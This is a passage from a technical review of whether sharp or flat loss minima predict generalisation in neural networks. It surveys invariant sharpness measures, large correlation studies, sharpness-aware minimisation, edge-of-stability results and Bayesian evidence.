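Rescaling leaves the measure unchanged. To prove this, suppose that multiplying each weight w_i by a positive number c_i leaves the function the same for any weights. Any perturbation of the rescaled network can be written as δ_i = c_i δ′_i. In the constraint, δ_i/(c_i w_i) equals δ′_i/w_i, so the allowed values of δ′ are exactly the perturbations allowed in the original network. The perturbed weights c_i(w_i + δ′_i) compute the same function as w_i + δ′_i and so have the same loss. The maximum is therefore the same for both networks. For small ρ, the measure is ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries H_ij |w_i| |w_j|. In the small example, all four entries equal 1 everywhere on the curve, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

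Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this covers the main rescalings in modern image networks, including those created by normalisation layers. It does not cover the scale of the outputs. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by ten makes it more confident but doesn't change its chosen labels, so its test error stays the same. Cross-entropy loss penalises low confidence in the correct label. Under this loss, greater confidence on training examples that the classifier labels correctly flattens the loss surface. For a two-class linear classifier with one weight and one training example, raising the score for the correct label from 2 to 20 lowers the adaptive curvature from 0.42 to less than a millionth. Dividing each input's scores by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss removes this effect.

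*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) warns that a sharpness measure unaffected by rescaling may still be affected by other weight changes that preserve the function, such as those that mix weights. In a transformer's attention layers, for example, only the product of two weight matrices matters, so one can rotate both without affecting any prediction. The rotation generally does change elementwise adaptive sharpness.

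A more ambitious fix aims for a sharpness measure that stays the same under every smooth change of the weights that preserves the function. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, measure curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix G, which describes how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. Their sharpness is the trace of G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian of the loss. At a minimum of the loss, a function-preserving change transforms G and H in the same way, so its effects cancel in the trace.

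But G⁻¹ does not exist for a ReLU network. Rescaling the weights leaves every prediction the same, so G is zero in that direction, and the proof assumes that this never happens. In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonal entries of G and add a small constant to each, and they acknowledge that this version is only approximately invariant. In the small example, if the squared loss is read as the log-likelihood of Gaussian noise, G equals H at every minimum. Ignoring the direction in which both are zero then gives a sharpness of 1 everywhere on the curve, and for any other nonzero target. The measure is therefore invariant in this example but gives no information about which function the network has learned.

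Ahmed and colleagues also offer a generalisation bound as evidence that low Fisher-based sharpness leads to good predictions. But sharpness appears in the denominator of their formula, so the bound gets smaller as sharpness increases, which is the opposite of what their conclusion requires.

*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2021) gives a better reason to connect flatness with prediction. It defines relative flatness for one chosen layer. When that layer feeds a single output unit, relative flatness is the sum of the layer's squared weights times the trace of its Hessian. The full definition adds similar terms for each pair of units. Multiplying the layer by α multiplies the sum of squares by α² and divides the trace by α², so relative flatness stays the same. In the small example, it is a²b² = 1 for either layer.

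The cancellation can fail when the units that feed the chosen layer are rescaled by different factors. If two weights are both 1 and each has curvature 1, relative flatness is (1 + 1)(1 + 1) = 4. Multiplying one weight by 10 and dividing the weights into its hidden unit by 10 changes this to (100 + 1)(0.01 + 1), or about 102. Petzka and colleagues fix this by first rescaling each hidden unit according to how much its output varies over the training set.

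Approximating relative flatness can produce a measure that changes even when the network's function does not. In a classifier that turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that this does not affect exact relative flatness, but that an upper bound used because it is easier to compute grows without limit as the added vector grows. Even the common convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles the bound on average, compared with weights that average zero across the classes. Subtracting the average weight vector from every class's weights makes the bound invariant to these shifts.

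Petzka and colleagues use an identity to argue that relative flatness should matter. If a layer with weights w receives features φ, changing the features to φ + Aφ has the same effect as changing the weights to w + wA. A loss that is flat in w therefore stays low when the features of a training example shift slightly, as long as the correct label stays the same. New inputs often differ from training inputs by such a shift, but the argument requires that the training examples represent the data well and that labels rarely change close to them. Petzka and colleagues tested this on artificial data by varying the distance between classes, drawing 100 data sets of 500 points at each distance. The correlation between relative flatness and the generalisation gap weakened as the classes moved closer together, and disappeared when nearby points no longer shared a label.

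## Ten thousand trained networks: does sharpness predict test error?

Rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its test error, but this might rarely happen in ordinary training. Before 2019, most studies of whether sharpness predicts test error compared only a few networks. Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 and computed about 40 complexity measures for each.

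### Varying one setting at a time

Their main experiment trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, giving 3^7 = 2,187 combinations. The hyperparameters were batch size, dropout probability, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Repeating the experiment five times and training on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, brought the total above 10,000 networks.

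Training stopped when the loss reached 0.01, because otherwise a measure could score well just by reflecting how closely each network had fitted the training data. Data augmentation was left out for the same reason, because networks trained with it generalise better but often cannot reach such a low loss.

A single rank correlation over all the networks can still mislead. Depth had a large effect on the generalisation gap, so a measure that ranked networks by depth and guessed among those of equal depth would get τ = 0.362. To reduce this problem, Jiang and colleagues also took groups of three networks that differed in only one hyperparameter, such as learning rate, and computed τ within each group. The average over all 729 groups is the score ψ for that hyperparameter. The granulated coefficient is the mean of the seven scores:

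Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇)/7.

The depth-only measure gets a Ψ of just 0.11. The table gives results for some of the real measures on CIFAR-10.

| Measure | Overall τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, random perturbations | 0.293 | 0.360 |
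| Sharpness, worst perturbation | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Sharpness, worst perturbation relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |

Sharpness-based measures did best. The top one is 1/α′, where α′ is the largest perturbation, as a proportion of each weight, that keeps training error at or below 10%. It is similar to the measure of Keskar and colleagues, and its score was positive for all seven hyperparameters. Its Ψ is slightly higher than the 0.487 for the true generalisation gap with random noise of two percentage points added, but its overall τ is much lower than the noisy gap's 0.714.

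Five of the hyperparameters don't affect the parameter count, so they contribute zero to its score. The other two, depth and width, have values of −0.909 and −0.171, so bigger networks tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what parameter counting predicts.

Norm-based measures had mixed results. The spectral bound, which multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, was wrong on average for every hyperparameter. The path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output, was right on average for all of them.

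### Judging a measure by its worst case

Ψ is an average, so it can still hide failures. Worst-case sharpness without the adjustment for weight size has a fairly good Ψ of 0.398, but its score for dropout is −0.359. Dziugaite and colleagues designed their experiment to expose such failures. They trained networks that varied in data set (CIFAR-10 or SVHN), learning rate, width, depth and training-set size. An "environment" in their study is a pair of configurations that differ in one respect, such as a depth of 2 against a depth of 3. They trained each configuration with ten random seeds, so each environment has 100 pairs of networks.

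The sign error is the share of pairs for which the measure predicts the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap, with more weight on pairs whose gaps differ more. Random guessing gives a sign error of 50% on average. A Ψ of 0.516 corresponds to an average sign error of (1 − 0.516)/2, or about 24%. The robust sign error is the highest sign error in any environment.

In more than 1.6 million comparisons, none of the 24 measures had a robust sign error better than a coin flip. Each measure had at least one environment in which it was wrong every time.

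This is a harsh criterion, since a measure that failed in just one environment out of thousands would get the same verdict. The breakdown by type of change is more informative:

- Training-set size was the easiest. Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew, but some norm-based bounds rose instead, mainly in shallow, narrow networks.
- Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed.
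- Depth was hard, and many measures failed in most of the depth environments. A flatness measure from PAC-Bayes theory did well when depth went from 3 to 4 and failed completely when it went from 4 to 5.
- Width was also hard, partly because it hardly mattered. After Dziugaite and colleagues removed environments in which the difference in gaps was within the noise, only 328 of 4,000 remained.

The two studies got different results when depth changed. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that was much better than chance on average, whereas the best sharpness measure of Jiang and colleagues scored 0.824. Most of Jiang's networks used dropout and none of Dziugaite's did, and the hyperparameter ranges also differed. A correlation found in one population of networks may therefore disappear in another that looks similar.

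### Transformers and fine-tuned models

Both studies used small networks and small images. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied transformers, the architecture of most current language models and many image models. Their main measure was a version of elementwise adaptive sharpness, which rescaling does not affect. It used batches of 256 training examples and, in the ImageNet experiments, let each weight move by up to 0.2% of its size. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, which should have made the test easier because depth and width didn't vary.

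The first group consisted of 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The rank correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative. When sharpness was not normalised to remove the effect of confidence, the flattest networks tended to have the highest error.

The second group was the original CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, and 71 copies fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness did not identify the copies with the lowest ImageNet error. On three collections of unusual images, including sketches, the sharper copies consistently did better. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) tested nine fine-tuned CLIP models and found that overall sharpness failed to predict their performance on unusual images.

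Andriushchenko and colleagues tested 50 copies of the language model BERT, each fine-tuned with a different random seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between sharpness and test error never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where the error ranged from 45% to 95%. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reported that sharpness correlated strongly and negatively with the gap between training and test loss for GPT-2, an early language model, trained with the AdamW optimiser.

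These results might reflect the architecture, the larger data sets, or the fact that large models often don't fit their training data completely. To check, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets (convolutional networks with shortcut connections) and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, sharpness and test error were strongly correlated. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. Among the transformers it fell as low as −0.68, which neither large data sets nor incomplete training can explain.

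A small model suggests why no single definition of sharpness works everywhere. The model is a linear predictor with coefficients β_i = u_i v_i, where u_i and v_i are the trainable weights. With a suitable rule for scaling the perturbations, its average-case adaptive sharpness is the sum of the |β_i|, and its worst-case adaptive sharpness is the largest |β_i|. The coefficients (3, 0, 0) and (1.2, 1.2, 1.2) have sums of 3 and 3.6, so the first predictor is flatter on average. Their maxima are 3 and 1.2, so the second is flatter in the worst case. The sum is the better guide to test error when only a few inputs matter, and the maximum is better when they all do. The loss surface does not show which case applies, so choosing between the two definitions requires knowledge of the data.

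### A measure that correlates strongly

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that the earlier measures used the wrong feature of the Hessian. In their view, generalisation depends on how unevenly curvature is spread over the different directions. They take the eigenvalues λ_i of the Hessian for one layer, divide each by their sum to get proportions p_i, and define

Rényi sharpness = −(1/(1 − α)) ln Σ p_i^α,

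where α is a positive number other than 1 that controls how much the large eigenvalues count. With α = 0.5, four equal eigenvalues give −1.39. Eigenvalues of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give −0.50, which counts as sharper.

They varied the learning rate, optimiser and weight decay, and computed the rank correlation between sharpness and the gap between training and test loss. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

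| Network and data | Rényi sharpness, single layers | Rényi sharpness, whole network | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.59 to 0.78 | 0.48 | −0.05 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.45 to 0.79 | 0.68 | −0.65 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.51 to 0.89 | 0.78 | −0.54 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 0.63 to 0.86 | 0.83 | −0.76 |

These correlations are far higher than those for adaptive sharpness on the same networks. However, Zhang, Sun and Liu plotted the value of α that gave the highest correlation, which they could choose only after seeing the generalisation gaps. In 1,451 of 1,630 cases the best α agreed with a rule based on the shape of the eigenvalue distribution, so choosing α this way probably doesn't account for the whole effect. Each comparison also uses only one architecture, so we can't tell how well the measure would work when depth or dropout changes.

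Even if the correlation holds up, it gives little support to the original idea of flatness. Rényi sharpness depends only on the proportions p_i, so multiplying every eigenvalue by 100 leaves it unchanged. This is why multiplying a whole layer by a constant does not affect the measure, but it also means that a minimum where the loss rises 100 times as fast in every direction counts as equally flat. Rescaling a single hidden unit can still change the measure. If a layer has two eigenvalues of 1, one for each of two units, multiplying the weights into one unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 changes the proportions from 50:50 to about 1:99, although the network still computes the same function.

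### Sharper networks that generalise better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that common ways of improving a network often make it sharper. They trained networks under six conditions, using the same ten sets of starting weights and the same order of training examples in each. One of the methods was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which is meant to find flat minima. The table gives averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The Fisher–Rao norm measures how strongly the loss responds to proportional changes in the weights. A higher norm means a sharper minimum, as does a higher value of relative flatness, despite its name.

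| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Generalisation gap (points) | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0 | 28.1 | 0.032 | 34.6 |
| Weight decay | 72.1 | 27.9 | 0.065 | 59.8 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 20.6 | 0.107 | 75.1 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2 | 19.8 | 0.127 | 88.8 |
| Augmentation | 88.6 | 10.4 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8 | 6.9 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

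The gap shrinks and both measures of sharpness rise with each row down the table, so the gap's rank correlation with each measure is −1 across the six averages. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that sharpness reflects the complexity of the learned function, and that a good function for a hard task may have to be complex.

Lower confidence may explain part of the pattern. Training accuracy (test accuracy plus the gap) is 100% in the first four rows but 99.0% and 97.7% in the last two. Networks trained on altered images are probably less confident about the originals, and under cross-entropy loss that alone would make them look sharper. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding augmentation. Lower confidence doesn't obviously explain the third and fourth rows, where the minima are two to four times as sharp as the baseline and accuracy is 7 to 8 points higher.

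An artificial task gives cleaner evidence. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate points on two concentric circles, then moved the circles closer together. Sharpness rose as the circles got closer, but every network classified all the test points correctly at every spacing, and the generalisation gap stayed at zero.

The pattern has exceptions. On TinyImageNet, neither SAM nor weight decay alone made ResNet-18 significantly sharper. Among CIFAR-10 networks trained without regularisation, flatter minima went with smaller generalisation gaps, but this trend disappeared among those trained with augmentation and SAM. Pooling groups like these can reverse a trend that holds within one of them, an effect called Simpson's paradox.

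### Small changes in training

A useful measure should also stay fairly stable when a change in training barely affects test error. Zhang and Louis (2025) tested this in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, mainly on the path norm, one of the more successful measures in the 2019 study. They trained a ResNet-50 on different-sized training sets from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

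With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 10^5 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was about 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 10^5 and 10^6 and fell by four orders of magnitude as data were added. Test error hardly differed among the three settings. The path norm is unaffected by rescaling, so invariance to rescaling is evidently not enough to make a measure stable.

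PAC-Bayes measures of sharpness were less sensitive to the optimiser, but one of them took nearly the same values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the three data sets differ greatly in difficulty and so in test error. A bound computed from the evidence P(S) ranked the data sets correctly by test error.

### Learning rate as a common cause

Much of the conflict between these studies could arise because sharpness often reflects how a network was trained. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, higher learning rates led to flatter minima for both ResNets and transformers. A high learning rate often helps a ResNet trained from scratch, so flatness correlates with low test error there. Fine-tuning CLIP at a high learning rate damages features that the model learned from a much larger data set, so flatness correlates with high error on unusual images. The learning rate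 alone would produce both correlations, even if flatness had no effect on error.

Batch size and weight decay can affect the noise in SGD in much the same way as the learning rate, so varying all three does not provide three independent tests. In Jiang and colleagues' results, the best sharpness measure scored 0.57 for batch size, 0.76 for learning rate and 0.74 for weight decay, but no more than 0.30 for dropout, optimiser or width. The only high score outside the three noise-related settings was 0.82, for depth.

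Jiang and colleagues tried to allow for common causes by scoring how much a measure helps identify which of two networks has the larger gap, once the values of up to two hyperparameters are known. The score runs from 0 to 1, and they kept the lowest score over all choices of those hyperparameters. Sharpness relative to weight size scored only 0.054, just behind a version of the spectral bound at 0.056. The spectral bound can do well here because the score ignores direction, so a measure that consistently picks the wrong network still counts as informative. Parameter count scored zero, and the true gap with two points of noise added scored 0.164. Fixing two hyperparameters leaves at least one of batch size, learning rate and weight decay free to vary, so SGD noise could still be driving both sharpness and the gap.

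The unconditional claim that flatter minima generalise better is about correlation, so the negative results for CLIP, GPT-2 and CIFAR-10 transformers refute it. A narrower correlation, such as one among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, can still help predict test error. But none of these studies can determine whether making a given network flatter, with the rest of its training unchanged, would lower its test error.

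## Training for flatness: does it cause better generalisation?

Testing whether flatness itself improves generalisation requires changing flatness deliberately. Some optimisers do this by searching for flat minima, and they often lower the test error of image classifiers, which is the strongest evidence that flatness helps.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the training loss L at the weights w with the highest loss within a distance ρ of w. The aim is then to find the w that minimises

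max L(w + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

Searching the whole neighbourhood would cost too much, so their algorithm, SAM, makes a single guess at its worst point. Each update has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the batch loss at w.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to ŵ = w + ρg/‖g‖, and compute the gradient there.
3. Go back to w and step downhill along the gradient from ŵ, so that w_new = w − η∇L(ŵ), where η is the learning rate.

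A SAM update needs two gradients instead of one, so Foret and colleagues let ordinary SGD run for twice as many passes through the data and kept its best score. SAM reduced the test error of a WideResNet (a ResNet with wider layers) from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it reduced the error of a 152-layer ResNet from 20.3% to 18.4%. The gains were much larger when some training labels were wrong. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels randomly flipped, SGD reached 68.8% test accuracy and SAM reached 93.4%.

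SAM also found flatter minima. In one WideResNet, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian ended at about 24 with SGD and 1.0 with SAM. But SAM can lower sharpness without changing what a network computes. The two-weight network abx, for example, computes the same function everywhere on the curve ab = 1. The gradient at the uphill point changes the larger weight slightly more than the gradient at the starting point would. For small η, each SAM step near the curve therefore shrinks the difference a² − b² by a fraction of about 2ηρ². Starting near (2, 0.5), where the curvature is 4.25, SAM drifts along the curve towards (1, 1), where the curvature is 2, while the network's predictions barely change. A drop in the top eigenvalue therefore doesn't by itself show that flatness caused the drop in test error.

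There are other reasons to doubt that SAM works only by lowering sharpness. Foret and colleagues found that SAM generalised better when they computed a separate uphill move for each small group of examples, although the theorem that motivated it concerns the loss on the whole training set. That theorem also contains a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ², so it does not guarantee good predictions from low sharpness alone. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) cites work by Baek and colleagues linking SAM's resistance to wrong labels with its effect on the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that SAM made ResNet-18 more accurate on CIFAR-10 but also sharper.

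SAM also only roughly minimises its own objective. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, plotted the loss around the weights during training. The gradient measured after SAM's uphill step pointed towards the worst nearby point better than the local gradient did, but it was often inaccurate, and taking several uphill steps could make it worse. They built a version that estimates this direction explicitly, and it consistently beat SAM. This favours the flatness explanation, since following the objective more closely improved performance. But when Foret and colleagues restored the second-derivative terms that SAM leaves out of its gradient, which should also make it follow the objective more closely, performance got worse.

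### Flatter language models forget less

A recent test on language models separates two benefits that flatness might have. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with SAM and with AdamW, the usual optimiser. On held-out text of the kind used in training, the SAM models did no better than the AdamW models and sometimes did worse. (The comparison slightly favours AdamW, because Watts and colleagues tuned the learning rates for it and reused them for SAM.)

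SAM's advantage appeared when Watts and colleagues trained the models further on different data. After fine-tuning on computer code, loss on the original kind of text rose by 0.5 for a 60-million-parameter AdamW model, but by only 0.1 for a SAM model that had learned the code equally well. They also gave an existing billion-parameter model a short extra phase of training with SAM. Compared with the standard recipe, this reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 40% after rounding the weights to 4 bits.

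We would expect this from the definition of flatness. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a small amount Δ from a minimum, the original loss rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the Hessian, so lower curvature in that direction means less forgetting. Flatness is useful here because fine-tuning changes the weights. SAM did not help with predicting new text from the same source, which does not change the weights.

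### Rewarding sharpness

If good generalisation requires flatness, keeping a network away from flat solutions should make it generalise worse. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding a reward for sharpness to the training loss. It measured sharpness using relative flatness, where a higher value means a sharper solution. A ResNet trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached about 60% validation accuracy, compared with 78% for ordinary training. A vision transformer trained on 100 of the ImageNet classes reached 38%, compared with 43%. Removing the reward partway through training returned accuracy to its usual level and, on CIFAR-10, reduced relative flatness from 2,210 to 1.9.

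As a control, Han and colleagues also penalised neural collapse, in which a network's internal representations of images from the same class cluster tightly together. This often happens late in training. Penalising it did not reduce accuracy, so not every interference with training is harmful. They conclude that relative flatness is "potentially necessary" for generalisation.

Their reward changes more than sharpness, however. They computed relative flatness with a formula for the last layer, which has weights W, receives features φ and assigns probability p_c to class c:

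‖W‖² ‖φ‖² (1 − Σ p_c²).

The bracket is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and largest when it gives every class the same probability. The network can therefore increase the reward by spreading its probability across classes, which the classification loss penalises. To keep training stable, Han and colleagues fixed ‖φ‖ at 1 and capped ‖W‖ at 50. With ten classes the bracket cannot exceed 0.9, so the formula cannot exceed 50² × 0.9 = 2,250. The network's value of 2,210 is 98% of that maximum, so on average it must have spread its probabilities almost evenly over the ten classes, even for its own training images. Its actual predictions may have been somewhat more confident, because Han and colleagues softened the probabilities inside the reward. The reward's push towards even probabilities could easily explain the network's poor accuracy.

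Other results count against the claim that flatness is necessary for good generalisation. The networks that Mason-Williams and colleagues trained with augmentation were far sharper than their baseline but generalised better. Han and colleagues themselves note that encouraging flatness does not help much. They suggest this is because SGD already finds flat solutions, but the same result would follow if flatness were mostly a side effect of good training.

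### Flat solutions that memorise

Rescaling shows that sharp networks can generalise well, but it leaves open whether flat networks always do. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found that the answer depends on small details of the architecture. An input in their task is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer that fit the training set exactly under squared loss, and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. In the experiments, d was 30, the training set had 100 examples, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) used batches of one.

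| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | yes | yes |
| Biases in the hidden layer | no | no |
| Simplified batch normalisation | yes, for suitable training sets | yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

A bias is a constant added to a unit's input, which sets where the unit switches on. With biases, a network can give each training example its own hidden unit that is inactive on every other input. Such a network outputs 0 for anything outside the training set, so it has learned nothing about the rule. Yet it can be as flat as any network that fits the data exactly. If only one unit is active on an example, with activation h and output weight v, fitting that example requires vh = ±1. For d = 30, the squared length of the output's gradient is then 31v² + h², which is at least 2√31. This bound is the same whether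 or not the unit is also active on other examples. The memorising network and a four-unit network that computes the rule perfectly can therefore both reach the lowest possible trace, which is twice this minimum, or about 22.3.

Removing the biases prevents this trick. Without a bias, a unit that is inactive on an input x is normally active on −x, so it responds to about half of all inputs and cannot respond to just one example. Wen and colleagues proved that every flattest solution generalises in networks without biases, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n for n training examples.

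Of the two networks, flatness is therefore sufficient for generalisation only in the one without biases. On the network with biases, SAM found a flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised worse. With layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden activations for each input, SAM generalised almost perfectly even though equally flat memorising solutions exist, so something other than sharpness must have steered it away from them. These are tiny networks trained on an artificial rule, but the results refute the claim that the flattest solution always generalises.

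Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, proved that a flat minimum can generalise poorly even when the loss is smooth and convex, so that every minimum is a global one. Their construction starts from examples that are strings of random bits, one for each parameter. Each example adds ½w_i² to the loss for every position i where its bit is 1. With n training examples and 2^n positions, there is about a 63% chance that some position holds a 0 in every training example. The parameter at that position can be large without raising the training loss, but it will raise the loss on half of all new examples.

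They then changed the loss so that it is zero whenever the penalised parameters have a combined length of at most ρ. Setting the unlucky parameter to 1 and the rest to 0 now gives a flat minimum, with zero training loss throughout a ball of radius ρ around it. For ρ up to ½, the expected loss of this minimum on new data is at least 1/16. The same problem has a sharp minimum with an expected loss of 0, the best possible.

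This rules out a general theorem that flat minima generalise in smooth convex problems. Methods that search for flatness can also fail in this setting, although plain gradient descent does well. Gradient descent on the worst loss in a neighbourhood can reach a flat minimum that predicts badly, and SAM can end at a sharp minimum or predict badly. However, these are worst cases. With twenty training examples, the constructed problem would need more than a million parameters. The failures also require particular learning rates and values of ρ, and the problem also has flat minima that generalise perfectly.

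### The edge of stability

The learning rate in ordinary training also limits sharpness. On a parabola with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, so the steps overshoot but still converge, while a curvature of 21 gives −1.1, so they diverge. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle at a minimum where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is above 2/η. In neural networks, this eigenvalue typically rises during training until it reaches 2/η, then hovers just above it while the loss continues to fall unevenly. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

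In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied what this cap guarantees for ReLU networks with one hidden layer that predict a number from d inputs. The training data are noisy, and the networks need not fit them exactly. If the largest eigenvalue is at most 2/η, the generalisation gap goes to zero as the number of examples n grows. But the cap allows so many functions that the worst-case error cannot shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). At that rate, halving the error takes about 45 times as much data when d = 10, and more than 10^15 times as much when d = 100.

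The cause is similar to that in the memorising network of Wen and colleagues. In high dimensions, a ReLU unit can easily be active on only a few training points. Its weights can then be large without adding much to the curvature, which is averaged over all the points. In one simulation, gradient descent with a large learning rate produced many such units and a mean squared error of about 1.1, whereas weight decay prevented them and reduced the error to 0.055. Guarantees based on small weights do not deteriorate in this way. Flatness is sufficient here only in principle, because it would require an impractical amount of data. Real images may be easier than this worst case, because they do not fill their input space evenly.

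Small weights are another possible explanation for good generalisation. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026) found that raising the learning rate of gradient descent can reduce sharpness while making the weights larger. They trained networks from the same starting weights at many learning rates, mostly on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. Below a critical learning rate, the final sharpness and weight size changed little. Above it, sharpness fell in line with 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and the weights grew. Test error was never lowest where the weights were smallest. In some settings, most clearly on MNIST with squared loss, it was lowest at an intermediate learning rate, but in others it kept falling as the learning rate rose.

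They explain the trade-off with a model that predicts w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ + … and is trained on a single example. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂ and the example is x = (1, 2), y = 3. The table compares three exact fits. The last column assumes new inputs are independent standard normal draws.

| Fit | Coefficients (w₁², w₂²) | Sum of squared weights | Sharpness | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
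| Smallest weights | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 24 | 1.25 |
| True rule | (1, 1) | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Lowest sharpness | (3, 0) | 3 | 12 | 5 |

The flattest fit is the worst of the three. A learning rate of 0.1 caps sharpness at 20, and the fit with the smallest weights under that cap is the true rule. A moderate limit on sharpness can therefore help even though minimising sharpness does harm. Matveev and colleagues also analysed a simple classification model in which minimising sharpness beats minimising the weights, so neither is better in general. If a higher learning rate improves a network, the improvement cannot all be attributed to lower sharpness, because the weights have changed too. Lower sharpness may be only a side effect of the learning rate, as the results of Andriushchenko and colleagues also suggested.

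The limit on sharpness also depends on the optimiser. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) studies Muon, a recent optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. Muon trained stably at a sharpness above the limit that holds for Adam, even after the curvature was adjusted for the way Muon scales its steps. On CIFAR-10 with a fixed learning rate, adaptive sharpness correlated with the generalisation gap among networks trained by the same optimiser, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.69. The correlation disappeared when the learning rate decreased during training, which is the usual practice. Under that schedule, Muon's networks were sharper than those trained with SGD and Adam but also more accurate, at 94% against 92%.

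SAM's gains on image classifiers are well established, but no experiment here changed flatness while keeping the rest of training fixed. The theorems show that flatness does not guarantee generalisation without further assumptions about the architecture and the data, and the evidence that generalisation requires flatness comes from a reward that also suppressed confidence. Flatness also has a clear benefit for networks that someone will later fine-tune or compress.

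## Bayesian evidence: where parameter counts and flatness come from

Parameter counts and flatness are both terms in one approximation to the Bayesian evidence, though they look like rival explanations of generalisation. *Bayesian Interpolation* (MacKay, 1992) proposed comparing models by their evidence, which is the probability a model assigns to the training data, averaged over the prior on its parameters. A model here means an architecture together with that prior. A flexible model can fit many possible data sets, but its probabilities for all of them must sum to 1, so it can't assign much to any one of them. A simpler model that fits the observed data equally well therefore tends to have higher evidence, without any added penalty for complexity.

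With one parameter, the evidence is roughly the probability of the data at the best setting multiplied by the Occam factor, which is the share of the prior mass on settings that fit the data. If the prior spreads the parameter evenly over a range of width 10, and only a range of width 0.1 fits the data, the Occam factor is 0.01. MacKay would describe this model as 100 equivalent submodels, of which one fits the data. A model without the parameter has higher evidence unless the parameter's best setting makes the data more than 100 times as probable. If every setting either fits the data perfectly or fails, as in the cat-and-dog example, the evidence P(S) equals the Occam factor.

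MacKay tested the idea by fitting a curve to noisy points with 60 fixed basis functions, varying how strongly the prior favoured small coefficients. A strong preference made the curve too smooth, and a very weak one made it oscillate to follow the noise. The evidence, which is computed from the training data alone, peaked between these extremes at a strength of 2.5, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 5.0. Two test sets, each more than twice the size of the training set, gave less precise estimates of the best strength.

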